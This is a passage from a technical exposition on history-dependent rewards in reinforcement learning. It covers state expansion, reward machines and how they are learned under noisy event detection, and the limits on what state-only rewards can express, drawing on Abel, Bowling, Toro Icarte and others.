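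*Decision-Theoretic Planning* (Boutilier, Dean and Hanks, 2011) describes an office robot whose state already includes such a bit. The state consists of the robot's location (five values), the tidiness of a lab (five values) and four yes-or-no features, one of which is whether the user has an outstanding request for coffee. A request turns this feature on and a delivery turns it off. This gives 5 × 5 × 2⁴ = 400 states, compared with 200 without the request feature. Adding one bit at most doubles the number of states, and it may add fewer if some combinations cannot occur.

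### What time limits and extra rules cost

One bit cannot record how long ago coffee was requested. Rewarding only the first cup delivered within k steps of a request requires adding a counter to the state, as the pause did. The counter holds the number of steps since the latest unanswered request, from 1 to k, or a separate value if no request is still within the limit. It has k + 1 possible values, so a limit of five steps multiplies the number of states by at most six.

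Rewarding a cup only if somebody asked exactly k steps earlier, rather than within the last k steps, can make the record much larger. Recording only the latest request is no longer enough, because each request becomes due at a different step. The state must record whether somebody asked at each of the last k steps, which can take 2ᵏ values. For k = 20, that is 1,048,576 values, compared with 21 for the "within 20 steps" rule.

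The algorithm can use fewer states by storing only the request history that each original state needs. *Rewarding Behaviors* works through the formula G ∧ ⊖⊖C, which rewards a cup exactly two steps after a request. The four combinations of C and G are the original states. In the two states without a cup, the current reward is zero anyway, so the label only needs to show whether somebody asked one step ago. In the two states with a cup, it must also show whether somebody asked two steps ago. The total is 2 × 2 + 2 × 4 = 12 states instead of 16.

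*Specifying Non-Markovian Rewards in MDPs Using LDL on Finite Traces (Preliminary Version)* (Brafman, De Giacomo and Patrizi, 2017) builds one finite automaton for each rule, a machine with a fixed number of internal states that updates at every step. The expanded state combines the original state with the current state of every automaton. A designer can add a rule without rebuilding the other automata, but each new rule multiplies the number of states. If ten people can each order coffee, ten request bits turn the robot's 200 states into as many as 204,800. If each order also has a limit of five steps, there can be 200 × 6¹⁰ states, or about 12 billion.

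Rules about the same event can share a record. The graded rewards for delivery within one, two and three steps would need counters with two, three and four values, which multiply to 24 combinations. But all three counters depend on the time since the latest request, so only four combinations can occur.

Some methods also avoid listing every state. In *Structured Solution Methods for Non-Markovian Decision Processes*, Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove (1997) store the history as yes-or-no variables, with at most one for each temporal operator in the formulas. The number of possible states still grows exponentially with the number of variables, but the solution method can ignore a variable where it does not affect the best action. For example, if bad weather makes a delivery too risky to attempt, the age of the order no longer matters. They also describe a rule of the "exactly k steps" kind where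 this may not help, because the best policy may need the full record of the last k steps.

### Is the limit trivial?

If one bit is enough to fix the coffee reward, one could object that state-only rewards have no real limit and that the designer chose a poor state. This objection rests on a mathematical point made by Boutilier and colleagues. The Markov property belongs to a model, not to the system it describes, and any model that depends on at most the last k states can be converted into a larger Markov model. Brafman and colleagues call expanding the state "a well-known idea".

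The objection is correct for any rule that needs only a finite record. But no finite record is large enough if requests can pile up without limit and the robot should earn one reward for each. Even when a finite record is enough, somebody has to find a suitable state, solve the larger problem and make the record available to the agent.

Finding the state requires knowing which parts of the history matter. If the coffee rule has no time limit, storing the last 20 states is not enough, because a request may be 21 steps old. Storing the whole history would work, but it needs unlimited memory when one bit is enough. A designer can choose that bit only after working out the rule. Gaon and Brafman (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards*, point out that the earlier conversion methods need complete knowledge of the reward structure, which an agent learning by trial and error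 does not have.

Gaon and Brafman therefore try to learn the record from experience. Their agent stores the trajectories that led to a reward and those that did not, infers an automaton that tells the two apart, and adds the automaton's state to its own. They prove that some versions of this method eventually reach an optimal policy, provided that a finite automaton can describe the reward rule and the agent keeps trying every action. They also note that inferring the exact automaton from an arbitrary set of examples is computationally hard. The method still needs a history-dependent reward, because the agent can learn that requests matter only if whoever gives the rewards already takes requests into account.

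Researchers are still developing methods that do not need a hand-built record. *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines* (2025) notes that much of the literature assumes that the rule is given and that the agent can observe the events in it, and proposes a way to learn without either assumption. For rules with detailed timing, *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) describes adding recent states as a common remedy. However, it says that no existing method that learns without a model of its environment can handle the full range of these rules without an intractably large history.

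The agent must also be able to use the record. Suppose the owner's reward correctly distinguishes requested cups from unwanted ones, but the robot is in the kitchen and cannot hear the requests. If people ask 30 per cent of the time, the average reward for a cup is 0.3 × 10 − 4 = −1, so the robot never makes coffee. If they ask 50 per cent of the time, the average is 1, so it makes coffee every hour. Gaon and Brafman describe the same two outcomes for an agent that ignores the role of history. With access to the request bit, the robot would average 1.8 per hour in the first case and 3 in the second. The update rule is simple enough that the robot could keep the bit itself, but only if it could observe both requests and deliveries.

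Another option is for a separate system to keep the record and pass it to the agent. *Restraining bolts for Reinforcement Learning agents* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot that serves guests at a party. It should bring each person exactly one drink and one snack, and no alcohol to minors, but it cannot identify people or remember whom it has served. A separate component, the "restraining bolt", tracks each guest's identity, age and what they have already received, and gives the robot extra rewards for following the rule. It also sends the robot a code for the current stage of the task. The robot never sees anyone's age, but it can learn which action earns a reward at each stage. De Giacomo and colleagues argue that without the code it could not act differently at different stages. They tested the approach in simulations of the party and in video games,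 including a version of Breakout in which the agent had to clear the columns of bricks from left to right. These tests show that an agent can learn from such a code, but the paper reports no comparison without it, so the claim that the agent needs the code rests on their argument.

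## Running errands in a fixed order

A single bit was enough for the coffee rule because the robot only needed to know whether a request was outstanding. An errand with several stages requires a record of how far the agent has got. In the standard example, from *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020), an agent moves one square at a time across a map of an office. It has to fetch coffee from a machine and take it to a room called the office without stepping on any of the decorations, which would break. The agent picks up and delivers the coffee by reaching the right squares. It earns a reward of 1 for completing the delivery and 0 otherwise.

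### An agent that sees only its position

*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) describes a successful run on a 12-by-9 grid. The agent starts at (4,6), steps left to a coffee machine at (3,6), steps back, and goes down two squares to the office at (4,4). It must therefore go left on its first visit to (4,6) and down on its second.

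Suppose the only exit from the coffee square leads to (4,6), the run ends at the office, and the agent sees only its position. If it always goes left at (4,6), it moves back and forth between that square and the coffee machine forever. If it always goes down, it reaches the office without coffee. Both policies earn 0, even though the reward correctly depends on the order.

Choosing at random helps a little. If the agent goes left with probability q each time, it delivers coffee in a fraction q of runs but makes some unnecessary trips. With γ = 0.9, its expected return is

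0.729 × q(1 − q)/(1 − 0.81q),

which is highest at q ≈ 0.70, where it is about 0.354. An agent that remembers whether it has coffee gets 0.729.

In some layouts, the route to the coffee machine and on to the office never crosses itself, so the agent's position shows which stage it has reached and one fixed action per square is enough. The reward must still depend on the order, or the agent could skip the coffee.

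In *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines*, Krug and Neider (2026) tested agents on a similar map. The agent had to visit one inner office, then another, and then return to its starting point. It earned rewards of 1, 2 and 10 for the three stages if it completed them in that order. An agent that saw only its position did badly. A neural network that received the last 100 states also did badly, although Krug and Neider judged that this should have been enough to cover the whole task. They add that longer windows of past states make the network harder to train, and that a designer never knows how long the window needs to be.

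### The errand as a reward machine

A reward machine stores the stage of the task instead of a list of recent states. It has four parts:

- a finite set of machine states, including a starting state and, if the task can end, one or more final states;
- a set of events, such as "the agent is at a coffee machine", with a labelling function that detects which events occur on the current step;
- a transition rule, which gives the next machine state from the present one and the current events;
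- a reward rule, which gives the reward for each transition.

This is what Toro Icarte and colleagues call a simple reward machine. In their general version, each machine state selects a whole reward function R(s,a,s′) instead of a number. The errand needs only the simple kind, with two machine states before the end:

| Machine state | Event | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coffee | Coffee machine | Has coffee | 0 |
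| No coffee | Decoration | End | 0 |
| No coffee | Anything else, including the office | No coffee | 0 |
| Has coffee | Office | End | 1 |
| Has coffee | Decoration | End | 0 |
| Has coffee | Anything else | Has coffee | 0 |

In the next table, one agent fetches the coffee first and another goes straight to the office.

| Step | Correct run | Machine state | Reward | Wrong run | Machine state | Reward |
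|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (4,6) | No coffee | – | (4,6) | No coffee | – |
| 1 | (3,6), coffee machine | Has coffee | 0 | (4,5) | No coffee | 0 |
| 2 | (4,6) | Has coffee | 0 | (4,4), office | No coffee | 0 |
| 3 | (4,5) | Has coffee | 0 | | | |
| 4 | (4,4), office | End | 1 | | | |

Under this machine, an early visit to the office does not end the run, so the second agent can still go back for coffee and deliver it. If it does, it finishes on step 8 with a return of 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.478. Stepping on a decoration ends the run with no reward.

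Both agents take the same step from (4,5) to (4,4), but one earns 1 and the other 0. A reward based on position alone cannot give the same step two different values. If the state is the pair (position, machine state), the two agents are in different states, so their rewards can differ while still depending only on the present step.

The pair also contains everything needed to predict the next pair. The next position depends on the current position and action. The events depend on that step, and the next machine state depends on the events and the current machine state. In symbols, with L for the labelling function and δ for the transition rule,

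p′((s′,u′) | (s,u), a) = p(s′ | s, a) if u′ = δ(u, L(s,a,s′)), and 0 otherwise.

The pairs therefore form an ordinary Markov decision process, and some memoryless policy on them is optimal. At (4,6), the best action without coffee is left, with a return of 0.729, and the best action with coffee is down, with a return of 0.9. The coffee rule expands the state in the same way, and its request bit is also a two-state machine.

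A reward machine can also leave part of the order open. For an errand that requires both coffee and mail, Toro Icarte and colleagues use four machine states before the end, one for each combination of items the agent may have collected: neither, coffee only, mail only and both. The agent can then collect the closer item first. If the coffee must come first, the "mail only" state is unnecessary.

### Learning from one step in every machine state

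Any standard learning method can work with these pairs. Q-learning, for example, stores an estimate of the return that will follow each action in each state. After every step, it moves the estimate for the action just taken part of the way towards the reward received plus γ times the highest estimate for the next state.

Toro Icarte and colleagues speed this up by giving the learner access to the machine. After each step, their method, counterfactual experiences for reward machines (CRM), calculates the reward and next machine state that the step would have produced from each possible machine state. The learner then updates its estimates for all of these states.

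Suppose all estimates start at 0, each update moves an estimate halfway to its target, and an agent without coffee steps from (4,5) into the office. The step earns nothing, but under the machine's rules the same step with coffee would have earned 1 and ended the run, so the estimate for going down at (4,5) with coffee rises to 0.5. If the agent later steps from (4,6) to (4,5), still without coffee, the estimate for that step with coffee rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225. The agent may therefore already know the way to the office when it first finds coffee.

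This is valid because the machine state does not affect how the agent moves, so the imagined steps have the same probabilities as real ones. Q-learning with CRM therefore still converges to an optimal policy if the agent keeps trying every action in every state.

A second method, hierarchical reinforcement learning for reward machines (HRM), learns a separate policy for each transition of the machine and a higher-level policy that chooses between them. It often learns faster at first, but each lower-level policy optimizes only its own step. The policy for getting coffee heads to the nearest coffee machine, even if another one would make the whole trip shorter.

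The machine can also supply potentials for reward shaping. With γ = 0.9, the potentials for the errand add 0.09 to the reward for each uneventful step without coffee and 0.1 for each one with it. They also add 0.9 or 1.0 for breaking a decoration, because every final state must have the same potential. The best policy stays the same, but the added reward for breaking decorations may mislead a learner at first.

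All methods in the experiments, including the baselines, received the machine state, so the results show the value of using the machine's rules, not of having a record of the past. On the office map, 60 independent trials covered four tasks: delivering coffee, delivering mail, delivering both, and visiting four marked points. CRM quickly learned to do all four optimally and was far ahead of plain Q-learning, while HRM settled on worse policies. The gap to plain Q-learning was much larger in a grid game based on Minecraft, where rewards were harder to find. The game had ten tasks, such as making a bridge from wood and iron. Shaping helped CRM and plain Q-learning on both maps, but not in the tests with continuous states.

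The clearest results come from a simulated running robot with six joints, which received a reward of 1,000 for each lap between two points. After training, CRM averaged 9 laps in 1,000 steps and HRM about 6. The baseline was no better than random even after 30 million training steps. CRM learned to slow down before each turning point, whereas HRM ran past it at full speed. In a second task, the robot only had to reach a distant point by running through a series of others, so attempts at one stage taught the learner little about the other stages. HRM did best, finishing in under 90 steps, while CRM was unreliable and took 120 steps in some of its successful runs. Both methods require more computation per step because they update more estimates.

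### Inferring the machine at a crossing

These methods require somebody to write the reward machine first. Xu, Gavran and colleagues (2019), in *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, try to infer it from experience instead. Their main example is a self-driving car that has to cross a residential area. On horizontal roads, which have priority, the car must not stop at crossings. On vertical roads, it must stop at each crossing for exactly one time unit. The car earns a reward of 1 if it reaches its destination without breaking these rules and 0 otherwise.

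The right action at a crossing depends on which road the car came along, which its position in the middle of the crossing does not reveal. Knowing the road would not be enough either, because the reward also depends on whether the car has already stopped at this crossing and whether it broke a rule at an earlier one. The machine has a state for each case:

| Machine state | What happens at the crossing | Next machine state |
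|---|---|---|
| On a priority road | Stops | Rule broken |
| On an ordinary road | Does not stop | Rule broken |
| On an ordinary road | Stops | Stopped |
| Stopped | Stops again | Rule broken |
| Stopped | Turns onto a priority road | On a priority road |
| Stopped | Goes straight on | On an ordinary road |

For the last row, the paper's text gives the priority-road state, which seems to be a mistake because the car is still on an ordinary road. No transition leads out of "rule broken", so a car that stops once on a priority road can no longer earn the reward.

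The method of Xu and colleagues starts with a guess at the machine and trains the agent with it, reusing each step for every machine state. It compares the rewards the agent receives with those the guessed machine predicts, and stores the run as a counterexample whenever they differ. It then looks for the smallest machine that gives the right rewards for all stored runs and continues training with that one. Without the size requirement, a machine could fit the data by memorising each run, which would not help predict rewards in new runs.

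Xu and colleagues prove that this process almost surely reaches an optimal policy, but the proof assumes extremely long runs, more than 10³³ steps for a grid of 108 squares and a machine with four states. Runs that long are sufficient but may not be necessary, and their own experiments used runs of 100 to 1,000 steps. Finding the smallest machine is also computationally difficult, as Gaon and Brafman noted, so in practice Xu and colleagues used a faster procedure that merges machine states one pair at a time but does not keep the guarantee.

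The method nevertheless learned optimal policies in the traffic task within 100,000 training steps, while two baselines were still earning almost nothing after up to two million. The inferred machine differed from the true one but gave the same rewards for every run that could occur. On an office map, the method reached the optimum within 150,000 steps, while the baselines reached only 60 per cent of it within 200,000. In a Minecraft-like game, the method needed 400,000 steps, and the baselines reached about half of the optimum within 600,000.

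One of the baselines added a bit to the state for each kind of event, showing whether that event had ever occurred. Once the car has stopped somewhere and driven onto a priority road, both bits remain 1 and no longer help it tell which kind of road it is on. Adding a record of the past to the state only helps if the record distinguishes between histories that the reward treats differently.

### Machines without a hand-written event detector

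Xu and colleagues infer the machine's states and transitions, but somebody still has to write the labelling function that detects a stop or a priority road. Krug and Neider remove this requirement with symbolic reward machines, whose transitions depend directly on the numbers that describe the state. For example, a transition might require the agent's horizontal coordinate to be at least 2 and less than 3, rather than an event called "left inner office".

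Their learning method also collects counterexamples and looks for a machine with as few states as possible. Its more general version is given only the form of the conditions, here a range for each coordinate, and a solver finds the boundaries. It reached the best possible score in both office tasks on the grid. On a version of the map with continuous positions, it scored well but not optimally. Some learned boundaries were off by up to about 0.002 of a square, and an agent in the strip between the learned and true boundaries can trigger the wrong transition. Coordinates also make the task easier than camera images would, because no simple range of pixel values corresponds to an office.

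*RM-VLM* (Parac and Ardon, 2026) starts from a written instruction and images. A large language model turns the instruction into a list of events and a reward machine. A vision-language model then detects these events by answering questions about the images, such as whether a drawer is open. In 120 attempts, 114 of the generated machines were equivalent to one written by an expert, and the other six were malformed. When the language model received the expert's list of events, all 120 were correct.

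Parac and Ardon then trained agents on recorded runs in three environments. They compared their method with three baselines that had no reward machine. One imitated the recorded behaviour, and the other two used rewards based on a vision-language model's judgement of the whole task. The table gives success rates for some of the tasks.

| Task | Best baseline | With machine and detected events | With machine and true events |
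|---|---|---|---|
| Grid: visit a red, then a green, then a blue triangle | 31% | 100% | 100% |
| Grid: visit six objects, red before blue before green | 0% | 98% | 99% |
| 3D room: pick up the red, then the green, then the blue box | 21% | 74% | 75% |
| Robot arm: put a cube in a drawer | 6% | 87% | 86% |
| Robot arm: close a drawer and a window, then lock both | 10% | 53% | 97% |

These policies were trained with the expert's machines, so the experiments do not test the whole process from instruction to behaviour. They still show that memory in the agent could not make up for the missing machine, because the baselines in the grid and the 3D room used networks with memory.

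A smaller test shows why judging the whole task is difficult. Parac and Ardon gave the vision-language model shuffled images from perfect runs of "reach a triangle, then a circle" and asked it to estimate the progress shown in each. The correlation between its estimates and the true order was 0.54. When visited objects turned yellow, so that each image showed what the agent had already done, the correlation rose to 0.88. When they used the detected events to split each run into its two stages, it rose to 0.99.

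### When the detector makes a mistake

A detection error makes a state-only reward wrong for just one step, but it can leave a reward machine in the wrong state for later steps. Suppose the detector in the office falsely reports a coffee machine while the agent is in an empty corridor. The reward machine moves to "has coffee", and none of its transitions lead back to "no coffee". The agent then walks to the office with nothing and earns a reward of 1. If the detector makes this mistake on 1 per cent of steps, the chance of at least one such mistake in 50 steps is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39 per cent.

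Missed events can be just as harmful. If the detector misses a car's lawful stop on an ordinary road, the traffic machine moves to "rule broken" and stays there. A missed coffee pickup is easier to correct, since the agent can return to the coffee machine, where the detector may register the pickup.

Even a good detector can be wrong surprisingly often when it reports a rare event. Parac and colleagues consider a sensor that is right 99 per cent of the time, both when the agent is at a coffee machine and when it is not. Only 2 of the 108 squares have coffee machines. If every square is equally likely beforehand and the sensor fires, the probability that the agent is really at one is

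(0.99 × 2)/(0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 106) ≈ 0.65.

Their method, Prob-IRM, therefore keeps a probability for each machine state instead of choosing one, and gives these probabilities to the agent as part of its input. After this reading, it assigns about 65 per cent to "has coffee" and 35 per cent to "no coffee". The calculation treats every reading as new evidence, so if the sensor fires again on the next step, the probability of "has coffee" rises to about 88 per cent, even if the same reflection on the floor caused both readings.

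Prob-IRM also infers the machine from unreliable records. It samples several definite versions of each run according to the probabilities of the events, then searches for a simple machine that explains most of them. The penalty for failing to explain a version is larger for versions sampled more often, so the search can ignore unlikely ones. It looks for a new machine only when the average mismatch over several runs is too large, because a single strange run may just be a sensor error. Parac and colleagues report that it performed about as well as methods with hand-written machines and better than a network with memory, in both discrete and continuous environments. But they assume the agent always knows for certain when a run has ended and whether it succeeded.

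Parac and Ardon measured how much such probabilities help. In the grid, they flipped the detector's answers at random 2 per cent of the time. On the six-object task, an agent that trusted every answer succeeded in 55 per cent of runs, and one that used probabilities succeeded in 79 per cent. On a task that required avoiding triangles, the figures were 70 and 85 per cent. Their method also uses knowledge of which events are possible. If a drawer must be unlocked before it can open, a false report of an open drawer cannot move the machine ahead while the drawer is still locked. When the robot arm had to open both a drawer and a window, using this knowledge raised success from 59 to 98 per cent.

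On the task of closing and locking the drawer and window, success rose from 16 to 53 per cent, still far below the 97 per cent reached with true events. This was the only task that required recognising a closed drawer and window, and the detector was right about the drawer only 75 per cent of the time and about the window 59 per cent. The method also requires the detector's error rate for each event, which Parac and Ardon estimated from a small set of correctly labelled runs.

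### What a finite machine cannot count

Even with perfect detection, a reward machine can represent only some rules. Toro Icarte and colleagues show that it can represent a history-dependent reward only if the reward depends on which of finitely many regular patterns the history matches. Regular patterns are those that one can build from single steps by sequencing them, choosing between alternatives and repeating. They include "coffee, then office", "never step on a decoration" and "an even number of visits", which needs two machine states. They do not include "return as many items as you took" if the number of items is unlimited.

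A machine with ten states cannot implement this rule. An agent might take anything from 0 to 10 items, which gives eleven cases, so at least two of them must leave the machine in the same state. Suppose these are 4 items and 7 items. If the agent then returns 4 items, it should earn the reward in the first case but not in the second. But the machine gives the same reward in both, because it starts from the same state and receives the same events. Adding states doesn't help, because the agent can always take more items than the machine has states.

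If the agent can never have more than 10 items out at once, 11 machine states are enough to keep count. A designer can often accept such a limit, but the limit is harder to notice when the machine is inferred from experience. If no training run involved more than three items, a machine that counts only to three can fit all the data, and its response to a fourth item is arbitrary.

Toro Icarte and colleagues suggest giving the agent an external memory for rules of this kind, but leave that for future work. Adding a whole-number counter to the state would make the reward depend only on the current state again. But there would then be infinitely many states, so a learner that keeps a separate estimate for each could never visit them all.

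## Making one choice match an earlier one

In an errand, the designer knows in advance which action is right at each stage. Other preferences leave the first choice open and only require later choices to fit it. Someone who wants to walk around a lake can go in either direction but should not turn back halfway. Abel and colleagues used tasks like this to prove that state-only rewards cannot express some preferences, and much of the later debate about the reward hypothesis concerns their examples.

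### Going around in either direction

Abel and colleagues illustrate the problem with a grid that has an obstacle in the middle. The agent should go all the way around it, either clockwise or anticlockwise. Suppose the grid is three-by-three, which leaves a ring of eight squares to walk on, and the state is the square the agent is on.

A state-only reward can make both directions best, for example by giving 1 for every step. But if always going clockwise is a best policy, then clockwise is a best action on all eight squares, since the agent passes through each one. The same is true of anticlockwise, so all 2⁸ = 256 policies that pick one of the two directions on each square are best. Some of them go clockwise on one square and anticlockwise on the next, so the agent can step back and forth between the two forever.

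Skalse and Abate give the exact condition for a set of policies to be the complete set of best policies under some state-only reward. Each state must have a list of allowed actions, and the set must contain every policy that keeps to these lists, including random ones, and no others. No such lists describe "go around in either direction", because the correct direction on a square depends on the previous step.

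The original paper uses an open grid on which the agent should always move in the same direction. Four policies are acceptable: always up, always down, always left and always right. A grid of nine squares has 4⁹ = 262,144 deterministic memoryless policies. If the agent can start on any square, any reward that makes the four acceptable policies best makes all the others best too.

The example is weaker if the agent always starts on the same square. Straight paths from one square never meet again, so the designer can make the agent go straight by giving a reward of 0 for continuing away from the start and −1 for turning. Some unacceptable policies still tie with acceptable ones, but they differ only on squares that the agent never reaches.

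### Two rooms and two buttons

The smallest example from Abel and colleagues has two states and two actions, and the agent should take each action in exactly one state. Suppose an agent alternates between a left room and a right room regardless of what it does, and presses a red or a blue button in each. The designer wants it to press red in one room and blue in the other, but does not mind which room gets which color.

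Let a and b be the rewards for red and blue in the left room, and c and d the rewards for red and blue in the right room. If the agent starts on the left and γ = 0.9, its discounted visits add up to 1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + … = 5.26 for the left room and 0.9 times as much, or 4.74, for the right. The last three columns show the returns for different choices of rewards.

| Left, right | Wanted? | Return | a = d = 1, b = c = 0 | a = b = d = 1, c = 0 | All rewards 1 |
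|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red, blue | Yes | 5.26a + 4.74d | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Blue, red | Yes | 5.26b + 4.74c | 0 | 5.26 | 10 |
| Red, red | No | 5.26a + 4.74c | 5.26 | 5.26 | 10 |
| Blue, blue | No | 5.26b + 4.74d | 4.74 | 10 | 10 |

The two wanted policies together use each of the four rewards once, and so do the two unwanted ones. Therefore

V(red, blue) + V(blue, red) = V(red, red) + V(blue, blue),

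where V is the return. Suppose both wanted policies have the highest possible return, M. The returns of the unwanted policies then add up to 2M, and since neither can exceed M, both must equal M. Allowing the wanted policies to have different returns does not help. If each of them beat both unwanted policies, the left side of the equation would be larger than the right.

A different discount factor would change only the weights. If the buttons affected where the agent went, the weights would differ between policies and the equation would no longer hold. Abel and colleagues show that the task would still be inexpressible, whatever the transition probabilities. If the two wanted policies tie for best, the argument about the ring applies. If one is worse than the other, changing its action in one room at a time can turn it into a best policy without ever lowering the return. But the two wanted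 policies differ in both rooms, so the first change produces an unwanted policy that is at least as good as the wanted one it came from.

### Three kinds of task

Abel and colleagues imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind and must convey it to a learner, Bob, through rewards. The task may be a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies that may leave some unranked, or an ordering of trajectories. An ordering of trajectories can express tasks such as reaching the goal safely within 30 steps or, if that fails, reaching a subgoal within 20.

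The two rooms are enough to prove the paper's theorem that each form includes tasks no state-only reward can express. Ranking the wanted policies above the unwanted ones gives such a task for policy orderings. For trajectories, the first two presses are enough. Red then blue returns a + 0.9d and blue then red returns b + 0.9c. These have the same total as the returns for two reds and two blues, so no state-only reward can rank both matching pairs above both mixed ones.

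Abel and colleagues also distinguish between requiring acceptable policies to tie for best and only requiring them to beat the unacceptable ones. Suppose that only blue in both rooms is unacceptable. If the other three policies all have the return M, the equation gives blue–blue a return of M too. But if the acceptable policies may have different returns, a reward of 1 for red and 0 for blue is enough, because red–red earns 10, the mixed policies earn 5.26 and 4.74, and blue–blue earns 0.

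### Letting the reward see the previous action

If the reward can also depend on the previous button, the agent can earn 1 for pressing a different button from last time and 0 otherwise, with nothing for its first press. Both wanted policies then earn 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9, and both unwanted policies earn 0. On the ring, a reward for continuing in the same direction works the same way.

In the corridor, both the reward and the agent needed a count of the waits. Here only the reward needs a record of the past, because an agent can follow either wanted policy by looking at which room it is in. Learning such a policy may still be harder without the record. For an agent that sees only the room, the average reward for pressing red on the right depends on what it currently does on the left. If it presses buttons at random, red and blue each earn a reward of 1 half the time, so it can't learn to prefer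 either from their average rewards.

Since either wanted policy will do, the designer could instead pick one and give 1 for red on the left and blue on the right. That works as long as the designer has foreseen everything that matters. Suppose pressing blue in the right room turns out to carry a penalty of 2. The chosen policy now earns only 0.53, while red in both rooms earns 5.26, so the agent presses red in both rooms, which the designer wanted to avoid. Tripling the designer's reward would keep the agent on the chosen policy, but the agent would still incur the penalty. Under the reward for changing buttons, the agent switches to blue on the left and red on the right, which avoids the penalty and still earns 9.

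### Testing whether a reward exists

Abel and colleagues also give a method that finds a suitable state-only reward or establishes that there is none. It treats the rewards as unknowns. For a set of acceptable policies that should tie for best, it has five steps:

1. List the neighbours, meaning every unacceptable policy that differs from an acceptable one in exactly one state.
2. For each acceptable policy and each neighbour, write the return as a sum of the unknown rewards, each weighted by the expected discounted number of times that the agent earns it.
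3. Require all acceptable policies to have the same return.
4. Require every neighbour's return to be lower than this by at least a margin ε.
5. Find the rewards that make ε as large as possible. If ε is positive, these rewards express the task. Otherwise, no state-only reward does.

All the conditions are linear in the rewards, so linear programming, a standard optimisation method, can solve the problem. (The rewards need upper and lower limits, because otherwise doubling them all would double ε.)

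In the two rooms, the neighbours are red–red and blue–blue. Step 4 requires V(red, red) + ε ≤ M and V(blue, blue) + ε ≤ M. Adding these gives 2M + 2ε ≤ 2M, so ε cannot be positive and no suitable reward exists. If only red–blue is acceptable and rewards must lie between 0 and 1, the largest margin is 4.74. A reward of 1 for red on the left and blue on the right achieves this margin.

The method can ignore unacceptable policies that differ from every acceptable policy in more than one state. Any such policy can be improved one state at a time until it becomes a best policy, which must be acceptable. The last unacceptable policy along the way is a neighbour of an acceptable one, and the original policy was no better than that neighbour. With four states and three actions, there are 3⁴ = 81 deterministic memoryless policies, each of which differs from eight others in a single state. Two acceptable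 policies therefore have at most 16 neighbours, compared with 79 unacceptable policies.

The computing time grows polynomially with the size of the input, but the input can be enormous. With 20 states and three actions, a complete ranking would cover about 3.5 billion policies. The method also requires that rewards can be any numbers. If each reward has to be 0 or 1, finding one that fits an ordering of policies is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case.

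The designer must also know the environment exactly. Abel and colleagues describe a task that a reward can express in either of two environments, but that no single reward can express in both. The same action keeps the agent in place in one environment and moves it in the other, so the agent should end up in a different state in each. Their example uses a reward that depends only on the state. A reward that also depends on the action would express the task in both environments, and they only suspect that similar cases exist for such rewards.

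### How many tasks are expressible

Abel and colleagues estimated how common inexpressible tasks are by applying their test to 200 random sets of acceptable policies in each setting. The default environment had four states, three actions and a discount factor of 0.95. They varied one feature at a time, such as the number of states or the number of acceptable policies.

In nearly every setting, some tasks were inexpressible. The expressible share was higher when acceptable policies only had to beat the others than when they also had to tie for best. It fell as the sets of acceptable policies grew, and fell clearly as the policies in them became more dissimilar. The experiments varied dissimilarity by taking one policy and changing its action in each state with a probability that was raised step by step.

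If the agent visits every state whatever it does, the argument about neighbours implies that a reward can single out a pair of policies only if they differ in exactly one state. With four states and three actions, each policy can be paired with 80 others, eight of which differ from it in exactly one state. A reward can therefore single out only 10 per cent of all pairs.

Abel and colleagues conclude that inexpressible tasks are not limited to contrived examples. But their experiment gives little idea of how often realistic tasks are inexpressible, because few people would want an agent to follow one of several randomly chosen policies. The share of inexpressible tasks also depends on how one draws the sets of policies, and the paper's appendix describes the default set size both as two policies and as a random number. Abel and colleagues caution that the trends may be specific to the environments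 they used.

A reward that sees only the current state can express many ordinary tasks, including any that the designer can describe by listing the allowed actions in each state. In a second experiment, the test produced a reward for two very cautious ways of crossing a small grid with a fire in it. Over 50 runs, a standard learner with this reward quickly found one of them. The usual reward of 1 for the goal and −1 for the fire led to slightly different behaviour. These results are unsurprising, since the designed reward already contained a great deal of information about the wanted policies.

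### The axioms behind a reward

Instead of starting from policies, Bowling and colleagues start from preferences over histories. Because outcomes may be uncertain, these preferences also cover gambles, such as an equal chance of two histories. Bowling and colleagues first assume the four axioms that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used to define rational choice:

- Completeness: for any two gambles, a person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
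- Transitivity: someone who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
- Independence: mixing A and B with the same third gamble, in the same proportions, does not change which is better.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

These axioms guarantee that every history has a score u, and that the better of two gambles is the one with the higher expected score. With such a score, a designer can always build a history-dependent reward. A state-only reward requires a fifth axiom, which Bowling and colleagues call temporal γ-indifference. They state it in terms of gambles, but in terms of scores it amounts to

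u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) [u(A) − u(B)],

where t·A is the step t followed by the continuation A, and γ(t) is a number between 0 and 1. An earlier step may weaken a preference between two continuations, but it cannot reverse it. Bowling and colleagues prove that a state-only reward can represent a preference exactly when all five axioms hold, provided that the discount factor may vary from step to step.

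The two-button task violates the fifth axiom. Let A be "blue in the right room" and B be "red in the right room", and give a history a score of 1 if it uses both buttons and 0 if it uses the same one twice. The axiom requires 1 = γ(red) [u(A) − u(B)] after red on the left, and −1 = γ(blue) [u(A) − u(B)] after blue on the left. No u satisfies both equations, because u(A) would have to be larger than u(B) in the first and smaller in the second.

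The counterexamples that rely on unreached states fail for a different reason. Bowling and colleagues assume that a preference between two policies reflects the histories they produce. Policies that differ only in what they do in a state the agent never reaches produce the same histories, so under this assumption neither can be preferred to the other.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, had already shown that different axioms lead to different kinds of reward. In their example, an agent takes an upper or lower path at a first fork, passes through a common point, and takes an upper or lower path at a second fork. The upper path is the better one at each fork. The four standard axioms still allow someone to prefer the upper path at the second fork if the agent took the upper path at the first, and the lower path if it took the lower.

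Memorylessness, the first axiom that Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh add, rules this out. It requires preferences between futures to be the same whatever came before. The score of a run then has the form

u(t·τ) = r(t) + m(t) u(τ),

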